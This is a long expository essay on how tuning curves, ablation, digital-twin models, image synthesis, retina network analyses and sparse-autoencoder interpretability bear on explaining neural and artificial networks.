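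eLife published the paper with three reviews, and one reviewer called the direct evidence for the paper's overall conclusion weak. The reviewers objected that the criteria were looser than those experimenters use. For example, the activity of the network's "head-direction" units also depended strongly on the camera's location, whereas location affects most real head-direction cells only weakly, if at all. When an experimenter moves a landmark, real head-direction cells also shift their preferred directions together, including cells that respond when the animal faces away from the landmark. The ring network would produce this shared shift, but separate responses to views would not. Many of the real cells also keep working in darkness, when a network that depends on pictures would have no useful input. The analysis does not include grid cells, perhaps the most distinctive spatial cells.

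Luo and colleagues replied that they meant the networks as null models, not as models of the brain. A null model shows what a researcher should expect to find in a system without the special function. They argued that anyone who discovers a new spatial cell type should first check whether an object-recognition network contains it too. They planned to blur the pictures to match a rat's eyesight and to try other rooms, but eLife still labels the paper "Not revised".

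This is persuasive as a warning. If a unit in an untrained network can pass the test for a place cell, then passing the test is poor evidence that a cell is for navigation. One reviewer answered that "place cell" is only a label for what experimenters observe, but many people take it to describe a function. However, Luo and colleagues did not quantitatively compare real place cells with the null model, so they have not shown that the real cells are no better.

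The exclusion test supports much less than the paper's title claims, because the researchers fitted a new decoder each time they removed units. Suppose two units both indicate the camera's position and the decoder uses only the first. If someone removes the first unit and refits the decoder, it will use the second and do just as well. In an animal, the cells that receive the first unit's signals cannot change their connections so quickly, so the animal might get lost. Luo and colleagues therefore showed that the information is spread across many units, but not which units are used. Their networks did not use this information to navigate, since the researchers added the decoders themselves. One reviewer suggested a better test, in which the network would have to navigate after losing its spatially tuned units.

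The reviewer also pointed to experiments on living animals that the paper had ignored. Robinson and colleagues (2020) used light to activate chosen place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor. Activating cells that normally fired near the reward made the mice behave as though they had reached it. De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) gave sleeping mice a rewarding brain stimulation whenever a particular place cell fired. When the mice woke, they went to the place where that cell normally fired. Decoding from an image classifier cannot outweigh this evidence, because these experiments changed the activity of place cells, or what followed it, and the animals' behaviour then changed.

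### Removing selective units from trained networks

Image classifiers can provide a fairer test if researchers ask about the task the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for units that respond mostly to one category of image, such as dogs. They scored each unit with a selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience:

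selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the category it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to every category scores 0. The index can miss useful units, because a unit with a little information about many categories will score low.

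Morcos and colleagues then set each unit's activity to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that read handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost uncorrelated (0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. DeepMind (2018), where they worked, summarised the result by saying that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but are no more important.

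That conclusion depends on measuring performance over all categories at once. Three months later, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the effect on particular categories well. These findings are compatible because a large loss in one category barely changes the average over many. If a network distinguishes 1,000 categories and losing a unit lowers its accuracy on one of them from 80% to 30%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Similarly, a person who could no longer recognise faces might do nearly as well as before on a test of a thousand kinds of object. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), removing selective units made the network worse at the category they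 were selective for and better at the others.

Redundancy is a further problem, because if ten units do the same job, removing any one may have no effect even though the network depends on that job. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2025) tested this in networks whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, where neighbours can develop similar preferences. In one version, removing a quarter of the units from regions where neighbours had similar preferences lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 30.5%, while removing the same number from regions with varied preferences lowered it to 21.1%.

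Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided the problem by changing how networks learn instead of damaging them afterwards. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the units' average selectivity. In one network, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had mostly disappeared.

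So networks can classify images well with hardly any category-selective units. This does not show that the selective units in an ordinary network are unused, because a network trained without them may have found another way to do the task. Similarly, networks can track position without grid cells, but this does not show that rats don't use theirs. Category selectivity is also a special case. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita (2018) in which removing units strongly tuned to orientation did more damage than removing weakly tuned ones. Orientation tuning is closer to what Hubel and Wiesel found in V1.

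Units with similar preferences can matter a great deal as a group. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used a network that had learned to tell images apart without category labels. They showed it pictures that neuroscientists use to find face, body, scene and word areas in the human brain, and found units selective for each. Then they trained a readout to classify images into 1,000 categories and, leaving the readout fixed, silenced one group of units at a time.

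None of the 1,000 categories was "face", but silencing the face-selective units made the network much worse at recognizing certain breeds of dog and objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Accuracy on the ten most affected categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Silencing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on those ten by 2.4 points. Silencing randomly chosen groups of the same size produced no such pattern. The more strongly a category normally activated a selective group, the more the network's accuracy on that category tended to fall when the group was silenced (average correlation −0.57). In this network, at least, tuning was a reasonable guide to function. Prince and colleagues tested the units that the existing readout was using, whereas Luo and colleagues refitted their decoder.

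### Switching face cells on and off

The evidence from brains is strongest for faces. Prince and colleagues list studies in which damaging or disturbing category-selective areas impaired recognition, including studies of brain injury, magnetic stimulation through the skull, electrical stimulation, and drugs that silence a small area. People with certain brain injuries can no longer recognise faces but still recognise most other objects. However, an injury usually destroys more than one kind of cell and can cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area.

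Stimulation can be more precise. In 2006 Arash Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky trained monkeys to report whether a very noisy picture showed a face. They passed small currents into clusters of cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Stimulating face-selective clusters made the monkeys more likely to report a face, and the effect was larger where the cells were more selective. This is direct evidence that a site's selectivity can predict its influence on perception. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in a patient who had electrodes in his brain for medical reasons. He saw parts of faces on ordinary objects such as a box.

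Silencing or damaging an area shows whether a behaviour depends on it, and stimulating it shows whether extra activity there can change what the animal reports. Neither shows how the cells detect a face. Electrical stimulation also activates thousands of cells, including some that are not selective, so it tests the whole site rather than individual cells.

Researchers can now both stimulate and suppress selective units in a single model. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model that identifies what an image shows and has clusters of face-selective units. Stimulating 15% of these units made it identify nearly every image as showing a face. Suppressing the most selective 10% impaired its recognition of faces, whereas suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left face recognition almost intact. Stimulating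 those other groups produced similar but much weaker effects, so the face result may not hold equally for every category.

Even where selective units clearly matter, two systems with "face cells" may do different things. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity in artificial networks* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) points out that the usual definition requires only a stronger response to faces than to other categories, which many different response patterns could satisfy. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared trained networks with brain scans of eight people viewing the same 515 photographs. After correction for noise, average responses in the human face area correlated at about 0.98 between one person and another. The face-selective units of even the best network fell 0.32 short of this human standard. For example, their responses to human and animal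 faces differed more than those in the human face area did.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also applied a strict criterion to untrained networks and found none that had face-, body- and scene-selective units. With a looser criterion, they found some such units, but the units' preferences did not hold up consistently on new pictures. This gives some support to the complaint that Luo and colleagues used too loose a criterion, although it concerns faces, bodies and scenes, not places. They also found that removing the category-selective units from trained networks barely affected how well the remaining units predicted activity in the corresponding brain areas. Like the exclusion test on spatial units, this test fitted a new model to the remaining units, so it shows where predictive information is, not what the network needs to recognise a face.

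A cell's selectivity may also change within a single response. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* describes work by Shi and colleagues (2026), who found that face cells in macaques first respond to images of any object and then quickly switch to responding only to faces. The switch probably coincides with a change from detecting a face to working out what it looks like. A tuning curve averaged over the whole response would blend the two stages. To learn which stage a monkey needs to tell two faces apart, an experimenter would have to silence the cells during one stage at a time, because silencing them throughout would disrupt both.

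## What models that predict neural responses have explained

Silencing face cells one stage at a time would take more trials than most monkeys will complete, and experimenters constantly run into limits like this. They can get around them by fitting a model to a modest recording and then experimenting on the model. Neuroscientists call the model a digital twin if it matches one animal's recordings closely enough to stand in for the animal. Some digital twins now predict responses to kinds of stimulus that were absent from the data used to fit them, and researchers have begun to take similar models apart to look for an explanation.

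### A twin of the mouse's visual cortex

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. Their network has four parts. One computes the mouse's view of the screen from the position of its eye. Another estimates the animal's state from its running speed and pupil size. Both feed a much larger core, which turns the video into a set of features. A readout then predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of 512 features at the centre of that neuron's receptive field.

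They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice, and then froze it. To model a new mouse, they fitted only the other three parts, using between 4 and 76 minutes of that animal's responses to natural videos. For comparison, they also trained the whole network from scratch on each new mouse.

With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse was enough for the median noise-corrected correlation on new natural videos to pass 0.65, whereas models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. For drifting striped patches, which none of the training data included, training on 16 minutes of natural video was enough for a median above 0.55, and models trained from scratch again needed over an hour. In the mouse with the most detailed anatomical data, scores on natural videos ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across sessions.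 Squaring the lowest and highest scores gives roughly 34% and 58% of the explainable variance, so even a very good twin fails to predict a large part of a typical cell's response.

Predicting responses to unfamiliar kinds of stimulus is hard. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict the brain scans of four people who each watched almost 80 hours of film and television. Most of the training data came from six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*. The predictions of the organisers' simple baseline model had an average correlation with the measured responses of 0.20 on the seventh season and only 0.09 on films of other kinds. These scores are for brain scans rather than single cells, so they are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' scores, but they show how much less accurate a model can be when the stimuli change.

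Wang and colleagues also measured tuning curves in their models. They showed the same moving patterns to three mice and to the mice's twins, and compared the preferred orientations of about 30,000 neurons with those of their modeled counterparts. The typical difference was 4° for the 11% of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, and 7° when they relaxed the threshold to include 43% of neurons. An experimenter with a good twin can therefore measure orientation tuning curves on the computer and use the time with the animal for other experiments.

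The twin also carries information about anatomy. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then imaged the same cubic millimetre of cortex with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues treated each neuron's 512 readout weights as a "functional barcode" and trained a simple classifier on the barcodes. It identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and which of 11 anatomical types it was with 32% accuracy, compared with 9%. The barcodes improved the type predictions even when a classifier already had each cell's depth. This check was needed because the types lie at different depths and recordings get noisier with depth, so the classifier could have relied on the noise. In companion papers, barcodes helped predict the shapes of some cells' dendrites. They also helped predict which neurons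 form synapses with each other, beyond what could be predicted from how close the neurons are.

None of these results describes how the cortex computes anything. A barcode gives a neuron's position among features that the network learned during training. A match with anatomy shows that cells with different shapes tend to respond differently, but not what the shape contributes. The connectivity result comes closer to a mechanism, but it indicates only that two cells probably connect and leaves the connection's function unknown. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their gain in accuracy to having more data, which is useful to know but doesn't explain how the mouse brain works. The core has no parts that correspond to particular cells, unlike the fly model that Lappalainen and colleagues built from a connectome. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick accept that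 the model organises information in ways partly consistent with anatomy, but conclude that this doesn't reveal the circuit's mechanisms.

### Driving cells with synthesised images

Researchers can also use a predictive model to create the image that it predicts will excite a neuron most. They start with an image of random noise, calculate how the neuron's predicted response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises the response, and repeat. Then they show the finished image to the animal. This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, because the image may resemble nothing in the training data, and if the model is wrong about the neuron, the image will not make it fire.

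In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo synthesised patterns to drive chosen recording sites in macaque V4, a visual area midway between V1 and the inferior temporal cortex. They first modelled each site using the internal activity of AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes this method and reuses their recordings from three monkeys. Also in 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues applied a similar method, which they called an inception loop, to mouse V1.

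Later experiments have made the tests more demanding. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) fitted models to V4 neurons and tested their predictions in later recording sessions. Images synthesised using the models drove the neurons about 2.5 times as strongly as randomly chosen photographs did. The researchers then altered ordinary photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice, choosing the changes that the models predicted would affect the neurons' responses most. Changes meant to excite a neuron raised its response by about 84% on average, and changes meant to quieten it lowered the response by about 33%. An image can be altered in countless ways this small, so finding two that push a neuron in opposite directions is strong evidence that the model's mapping is right for images close to that one.

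In a similar check, reported in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers used a model to find varied images that should excite a V1 neuron about as much as its best image does. They then altered the best image at random, keeping each altered version closer to it in pixel values than any of the varied images were. The randomly altered images drove the neurons only 55% as strongly. The varied images therefore reflect particular changes that the neurons tolerate, not just similarity to the best image.

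Cowley and colleagues' models predicted that the synthesised images would evoke stronger responses than any photograph, but the best photographs from a bank of 500,000 evoked responses about as strong (2.4 times the average). The researchers concluded that the models were overconfident about images unlike the photographs in their training data.

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* presents image synthesis as a way to move beyond correlation to causal evidence. This evidence is causal only about the effect of the image on the neuron, which any randomised stimulus experiment already tests. Experimenters can also find very effective images without a model or any other account of how the neuron works. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers connected an image generator to macaque neurons. A search procedure proposed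 a batch of images, scored each one by the neuron's firing rate, and used the scores to choose the next batch. A model's only advantage here is that it can predict which images will excite the neuron before they are shown.

Image synthesis seems more useful for discovery. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used digital twins of macaque V1 and V4 neurons to search for the images that excite a cell least as well as those that excite it most, partly by screening over a million natural images. A search for only the most exciting images would miss any pattern in what suppresses a cell. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* searched for the coloured, moving stimuli that most excite ganglion cells in the mouse retina. The paper acknowledges that this search shows only what the cells respond to. A comparison with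 natural scenes suggests why that might be useful to a mouse, and finding out how the circuit does it takes further experiments on identified cell types.

### Opening a model of the retina

Biologists already know much about the cells of the retina, so it is the best place to test whether a fitted model contains the right mechanism. For *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) showed salamander retinas 50 minutes of natural images and recorded the responses of ganglion cells. The images changed every second and jittered as they would with small eye movements. The researchers fitted a network with only three layers, because signals pass through three strong thresholds on their way to a ganglion cell's spikes. Each of the first two layers had eight types of unit, repeated across the scene. The network's predictions came close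 to the limit set by the cells' own variability.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then compared units inside the network with interneurons, the cells that lie between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. Other experiments had recorded 43 interneurons in different retinas shown a flickering checkerboard. Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed the network the same checkerboard and looked for the unit type that best matched each interneuron. The best matches were about as close as the best matches between one real interneuron and another. They compared single units with single cells, without the flexible regressions that make many such comparisons hard to interpret. However, they could choose from 16 unit types for each cell, most of the recorded cells were OFF cells, and the units tended to have stronger surrounds than the interneurons. They do not claim that each layer corresponds to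 one class of cell.

The network also reproduced a range of effects that physiologists had discovered with flashes and moving bars, although its training data contained neither. For example, real ganglion cells fire a synchronised burst when a moving bar suddenly reverses, and the model's cells did too. The network learned a computation only if the training stimuli made the retina perform it. A version fitted to random flicker failed to reproduce some of the effects above, and the version fitted to natural images could not pick out an object moving against a moving background until the researchers retrained it on responses to films of swimming fish.

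One of the effects had no satisfactory explanation. When a light flashes regularly, 6 to 12 times per second, a ganglion cell fires weakly after each flash. If a flash is then missing, the cell fires a larger burst, after a delay proportional to the interval between flashes. One theory was that bipolar cells, the interneurons that receive signals from the light receptors, oscillate at a rate that adapts to the flashes, but recordings suggest that they don't. Another theory combined ON and OFF pathways, but in that model only the start of the burst shifted with the flash rate, while in the retina the peak shifts too.

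Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, had already extracted an explanation from an earlier version of the network. Their method first measures how much each unit contributes to the response. It starts from a blank screen, which produces no response, and turns the stimulus up gradually, tracking how sensitive the output is to each unit along the way. A unit's contribution is

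A = z · ∫₀¹ (∂r/∂z) dα

Here z is the unit's activity for the full stimulus, r is the ganglion cell's firing rate, and α is the strength of the stimulus, from 0 (blank) to 1 (full). The integral is the average sensitivity of the output to that unit.

Suppose a ganglion cell fires at a rate of z₁ − z₂ − 1, or not at all when that value is negative. The full stimulus gives z₁ = 6 and z₂ = 2, so the rate is 3. As the stimulus increases from blank to full strength, the cell passes its threshold a quarter of the way along and is sensitive to its inputs for the remaining three quarters. The contributions are 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 and 2 × (−0.75) = −1.5, which add up to the rate of 3. A simpler method, which multiplies each unit's activity by the output's sensitivity at the blank screen, would give both units a contribution of zero.

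The first layer has 10,368 units, with eight types at each of 36 × 36 positions. When the whole screen flashes, all units of a type have the same activity, so Tanaka and colleagues could add up the contributions within each type, which left eight totals. They then built a small network from only the types with large contributions.

For the missing flash, three cell types were enough. An OFF type accounts for the small responses to the regular flashes, and two ON types produce the burst. The first ON type acts early and has a long memory, so the effects of closely spaced flashes add up in it and it contributes most when the flashes are fast. The second acts later and responds only to the last flash, so it contributes equally at every rate. The burst therefore peaks earlier after fast flashes and later after slow ones, even though no cell in the circuit measures the interval between flashes.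 The role of the ON types also agrees with drug experiments suggesting that the response requires ON bipolar cells.

This account has the form of explanation that mechanists ask for. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues, a group that includes all six people who wrote the earlier paper, gave a different version in 2023. They also found three pathways, and a reduced model with just those three again reproduced the main features of the effect, but two were OFF pathways and one was ON. Part of the difference may lie in the labels, because Tanaka and colleagues classified a unit type by its effect on the ganglion cell, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in at least one of their other analyses, classified it by its own filter.

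The papers also differ on why stronger flashes produce earlier responses. In the 2019 account, a fast OFF pathway excites the ganglion cell and a slower ON pathway then cuts the response short, more strongly for bigger changes in brightness. Tanaka and colleagues considered this consistent with all the existing evidence. The 2023 paper points out that when experimenters blocked the ON pathway with a drug, the OFF pathway still responded earlier to stronger flashes. It proposes instead that each pathway has its own excitation and inhibition, which differ in timing.

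An intervention on real retinas therefore separated the two accounts of response timing, which the network's predictive success alone could not do. No comparable experiment has yet decided between the two accounts of the missing flash. The general idea that pathways with different timing combine to track the rhythm is more credible because it held up in both analyses, but the details depend on which network the researchers fitted and how they reduced it. Tanaka and colleagues anticipated this dependence and proposed comparing the reduced models from many networks with different architectures and starting weights to see which features always recur.

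### Shrinking a model of visual cortex

Cowley and colleagues tried something similar in V4, where much less is known about the cells' inputs. They first trained a large model, with 60 million parameters, on three monkeys' V4 responses to about 78,000 images. It captured about 60% of the explainable variance, compared with 45% for the best standard image classifier. They then asked how small a model could be and still predict as well.

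A small network trained directly on the recordings captured only 11% of the explainable variance, because there were too few data. The researchers instead collected the large model's predicted responses to 12 million photographs and trained a small five-layer network for each neuron to reproduce them. They then removed filters that contributed little, stopping when accuracy began to fall. The resulting models had a median of 164 filters and about 12,000 parameters, and captured 55% of the explainable variance. Learning from the limited recordings had required a large network, but a model 5,000 times smaller could represent the function it learned for each neuron.

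This result bears on Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion that trained systems have no compact description, but does not refute it. They were concerned with everything a system has learned, whereas each of these models describes one neuron. But the compact models also have a lot in common. Cowley and colleagues built a version in which all the neurons shared the same first three layers. With only ten filters in each of those layers, it predicted responses better than the standard classifier, and accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. This suggests that V4 neurons differ mainly in how they combine a small set of shared features, a step Cowley and colleagues call consolidation.

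They examined that step in one model neuron, which responds best to a few small dots even though none of its filters detects dots. Four filters in the third layer each respond to one curved corner of a dot and pass their output to the same filter in the fourth layer. With a small dot, the four outputs land in the same place and their sum is large. With a large dot, they land in four different places, and two other filters that respond to long edges subtract from the total. For example, if each corner contributes 10 units and the fourth-layer filter responds only when it receives at least 25 at one location, a small dot supplies 40 there, while a large dot supplies at most 10 at any location. A tiny dot produces too little activity to matter.

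Cowley and colleagues tested this account by removing filters from the model, which nobody could do to the inputs of a living V4 cell. After they removed the fourth-layer filter, the model's response no longer depended on the size of a dot. No single third-layer filter was as important, and they could remove about 40 of the 54 filters in that layer at once without much affecting the preference for small dots.

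The explanation of the dot detector meets the test of intelligibility that Chirimuuta borrowed from de Regt, because anyone who follows it can see that enlarging the dot will weaken the response. This is some evidence against her expectation that an accurate network would remain too complicated to follow even after analysis. However, the researchers chose this neuron because its preference was easy to recognise, and other neurons may have no explanation this simple.

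The explanation is also of a compact model, which approximates a larger model that in turn approximates the recordings, so V4 neurons might prefer small dots for a different reason. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), the version in Nature, reports that models of V1 and inferior temporal cortex could also be strongly compressed, and it calls the dot mechanism "a testable circuit hypothesis". In Pecchia's *Small models, big insights into vision*, Matthew Smith, one of the paper's authors, likewise says that small models help researchers develop hypotheses to test in the lab. To test this one, an experimenter would have to find cells that respond to curved corners, show that they connect to a dot-selective cell, and silence them.

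### Accurate for the wrong reason

Whether examining a model's internals is worthwhile depends on whether a network that predicts well is likely to have learned the process that generated its data. Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied a case where that process was simple and fully known, training networks on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. According to Serre and Pavlick, the networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can use it to calculate the force on a planet as well as its path, but what the networks had learned was adequate for predicting paths and did not carry over to the related problems.

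Networks may still recover the process behind their data in other cases. Serre and Pavlick note that language models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations affect the models' output. But the network's failure in the orbit study can't be explained by the complexity of the true process. The process in cortex is far more complicated, and a neuroscientist who fits a network to it has no known process to check the network against.

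Psychologists face the same issue with Centaur, a language model adapted to predict human choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. It uses a plain-language description of the task and the participant's previous choices to predict the next one. It predicted new participants' choices better than established cognitive models did, and it also predicted choices well in unfamiliar variations of the tasks. Training it on human choices also made its internal activity more similar to the activity recorded in human brain scans.

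Serre and Pavlick summarise two objections that critics have made to Centaur. Its predictions often depart from human behaviour in well-known experiments. It can also do well in some cases without any information about the task, by exploiting patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, if people in an experiment repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time without any information about the options. A person has to read the instructions, so a model that can do without them must reach its answers in another way.

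The second objection is more serious because a higher score would not answer it. Centaur is still useful, though. If a psychological theory predicts choices much less well than Centaur does, the data must contain some regularity that the theory omits, and psychologists can look for it. That regularity may just be an uninteresting one, such as a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

Serre and Pavlick compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which built each planet's path from epicycles, small circles whose centres travel around larger ones. Enough circles can reproduce almost any repeating path, so a good fit is weak evidence about what moves the planets. They conclude that "even perfect prediction is no substitute for mechanistic explanation".

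The history of astronomy also suggests that it can help to test a model on a different kind of observation from those it was built to fit. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's arrangement did not allow. More measurements of planetary positions would not have exposed the error, because Ptolemy could have added circles to fit them. The orbit networks failed when tested on a different kind of observation. The retina network passed such a test when units fitted only to ganglion cells turned out to resemble interneurons, and Wang and colleagues' barcodes passed a weaker one when they predicted anatomy.

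### Whether to match the brain first

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) defend putting prediction first. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. Feather and colleagues extend his test to internal activity. A model passes if its behaviour and internal activity differ from an animal's by no more than those of two animals differ from each other.

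To apply the test, researchers choose a measure of distance and calculate it for every pair of animals, then for the model paired with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no reliable difference between the two sets of distances and the model's are not systematically larger. This resembles Cao and Yamins' rule for comparing models with brains, but adds an explicit pass mark. Some models are close to passing. Feather and colleagues put the best models of monkey inferior temporal cortex at about 90% of the agreement between animals on common benchmarks, and the best models of mouse visual cortex at nearly 90%. The best models of part of the monkey's frontal cortex fall far short.

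A model passes more easily when there are few animals. Three monkeys make only three pairs, and a two-sided rank test that compares three distances with three others can never reach the usual 5% threshold for a reliable difference, however bad the model is. Ruling out a bad model then depends mostly on the requirement that the model's distances not be systematically larger. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make the test too lenient, and treat a pass as a reason to collect more challenging data.

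Feather and colleagues argue for starting with prediction largely because models built from features that people found interpretable, such as the Gabor function in V1, have repeatedly predicted neural activity less well than trained networks. They think this is probably because populations of neurons are too varied to describe by hand. What counts as interpretable also differs from person to person, whereas anyone can check a prediction. Once a network predicts a brain area well, researchers have complete access to the network's internals, which they will never have with an animal. Feather and colleagues cite the retina studies as examples of how to use that access.

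Gifford and colleagues accept that better prediction does not necessarily bring better explanation, but they list three ways it helps. Prediction can show that a theory is wrong. Ranking models by accuracy can suggest which of their properties matter. Researchers can also run huge numbers of experiments on a model with few resources, then repeat the promising ones on real brains.

This is compatible with most of what Serre and Pavlick recommend. They want neuroscientists to interpret these models, connect them to existing theories and design experiments to test the connection. They think that even a mechanism the brain does not use can suggest useful hypotheses. They disagree with the optimists about what to expect from larger networks and more data. Both reliably improve prediction, but brains acquired their mechanisms through evolution and development, and Serre and Pavlick see no reason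 why a network without that history should converge on the same mechanisms. They suggest building in some of the constraints from evolution and development from the start.

If the aim is to find the mechanism, a close match is also weaker evidence than Feather and colleagues' proposal requires. The same kind of model fitted recordings from Qian and colleagues' line attractor and chain equally well, even though the two circuits work differently. Feather and colleagues reply that science can only rule models out, and that the remedy is more datasets and measures. That would help if the new data differed in kind, as the data from drug experiments on the retina did, but recording responses to more images might only produce several models that all pass.

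Feather and colleagues compare the present stage to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. People built working engines for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of them. But Sadi Carnot began that theory in 1824 by asking what was the most work any engine could get from a given amount of heat, and he answered with an idealised engine much simpler than the ones in use.

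## What the study of trained networks adds

A neuroscientist who can't yet explain a brain area can point to missing data, since nobody has recorded all its cells or cut its connections one at a time. Researchers who study artificial networks can't give this reason, because the computer that runs a network calculates the activity of every unit. They can save all of it, read every weight, and change any number partway through a computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists having this kind of access to brains and ask what work would remain before they could explain thought. They point out that researchers already have this access to artificial networks, limited only by available computing power. If a large enough stimulus-response mapping were an explanation, nobody would need a separate field to explain trained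 networks.

That field is mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as working out the mechanisms behind what networks can do, for scientific and practical ends. Most of the field now concerns transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. One part of the layer, attention, carries information from one token to another. The other part, the MLP, is a bank of neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

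### Tuning curves for language models

The obvious way to study one of these neurons is a tuning study that uses text instead of bars of light. Researchers run the model on a lot of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. If the passages are all about ships, the researchers label the neuron a "ship neuron."

This approach soon became difficult because many units seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. The directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

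Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the first network's activity in terms of a few items from a long list. Let x be the activity of one layer for one token. The autoencoder first computes the strength of each feature,

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the features' directions dᵢ:

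x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ, and the constants bᵢ and c to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the error in reconstructing the activity. The other term adds a penalty of λ for each unit of feature strength, which drives most of the strengths to zero.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the list has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activity is (3, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild it exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ. It can also rebuild it exactly from 5 units of the third direction alone, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third direction.

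Real lists of features are much longer, with up to 34 million in the autoencoders that researchers trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Adding a feature's direction to the model's activity changed the model's output in ways that matched the feature's label. But researchers still got the labels by looking at what activated each feature most.

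### What a label leaves open

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that predicted the emotional content. The researchers had tested a huge number of places without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem, since decoders, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For sparse autoencoders, they cite Heap and colleagues (2025).

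The main reason in that case is probably the structure of the text rather than chance. French words tend to occur near other French words, and random weights preserve much of that pattern, so an autoencoder could find a "French" feature in an untrained network. Luo, Mok and Love found place cells in untrained image classifiers for much the same reason. Some features of trained networks clearly depend on what the network learned, but an overall score for how readable the features are does not separate these from the rest, so researchers need to run the same analysis on an untrained copy. Meloux and colleagues would go further and treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, to be tested against explicit alternatives.

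The features also depend on the autoencoder. If the list in the example had lacked its third direction, the autoencoder would have described the same activity as two features instead of one, with no error either way. Zhimin Hu and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite Leask and colleagues' (2025) finding that such decompositions are not unique, and conclude that features are underdetermined as mechanisms. Knowing every number in the network does not resolve this, because the ambiguity is about how to divide those numbers into parts. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders trained separately on one network could learn different individual features that still occupied much the same subspaces.

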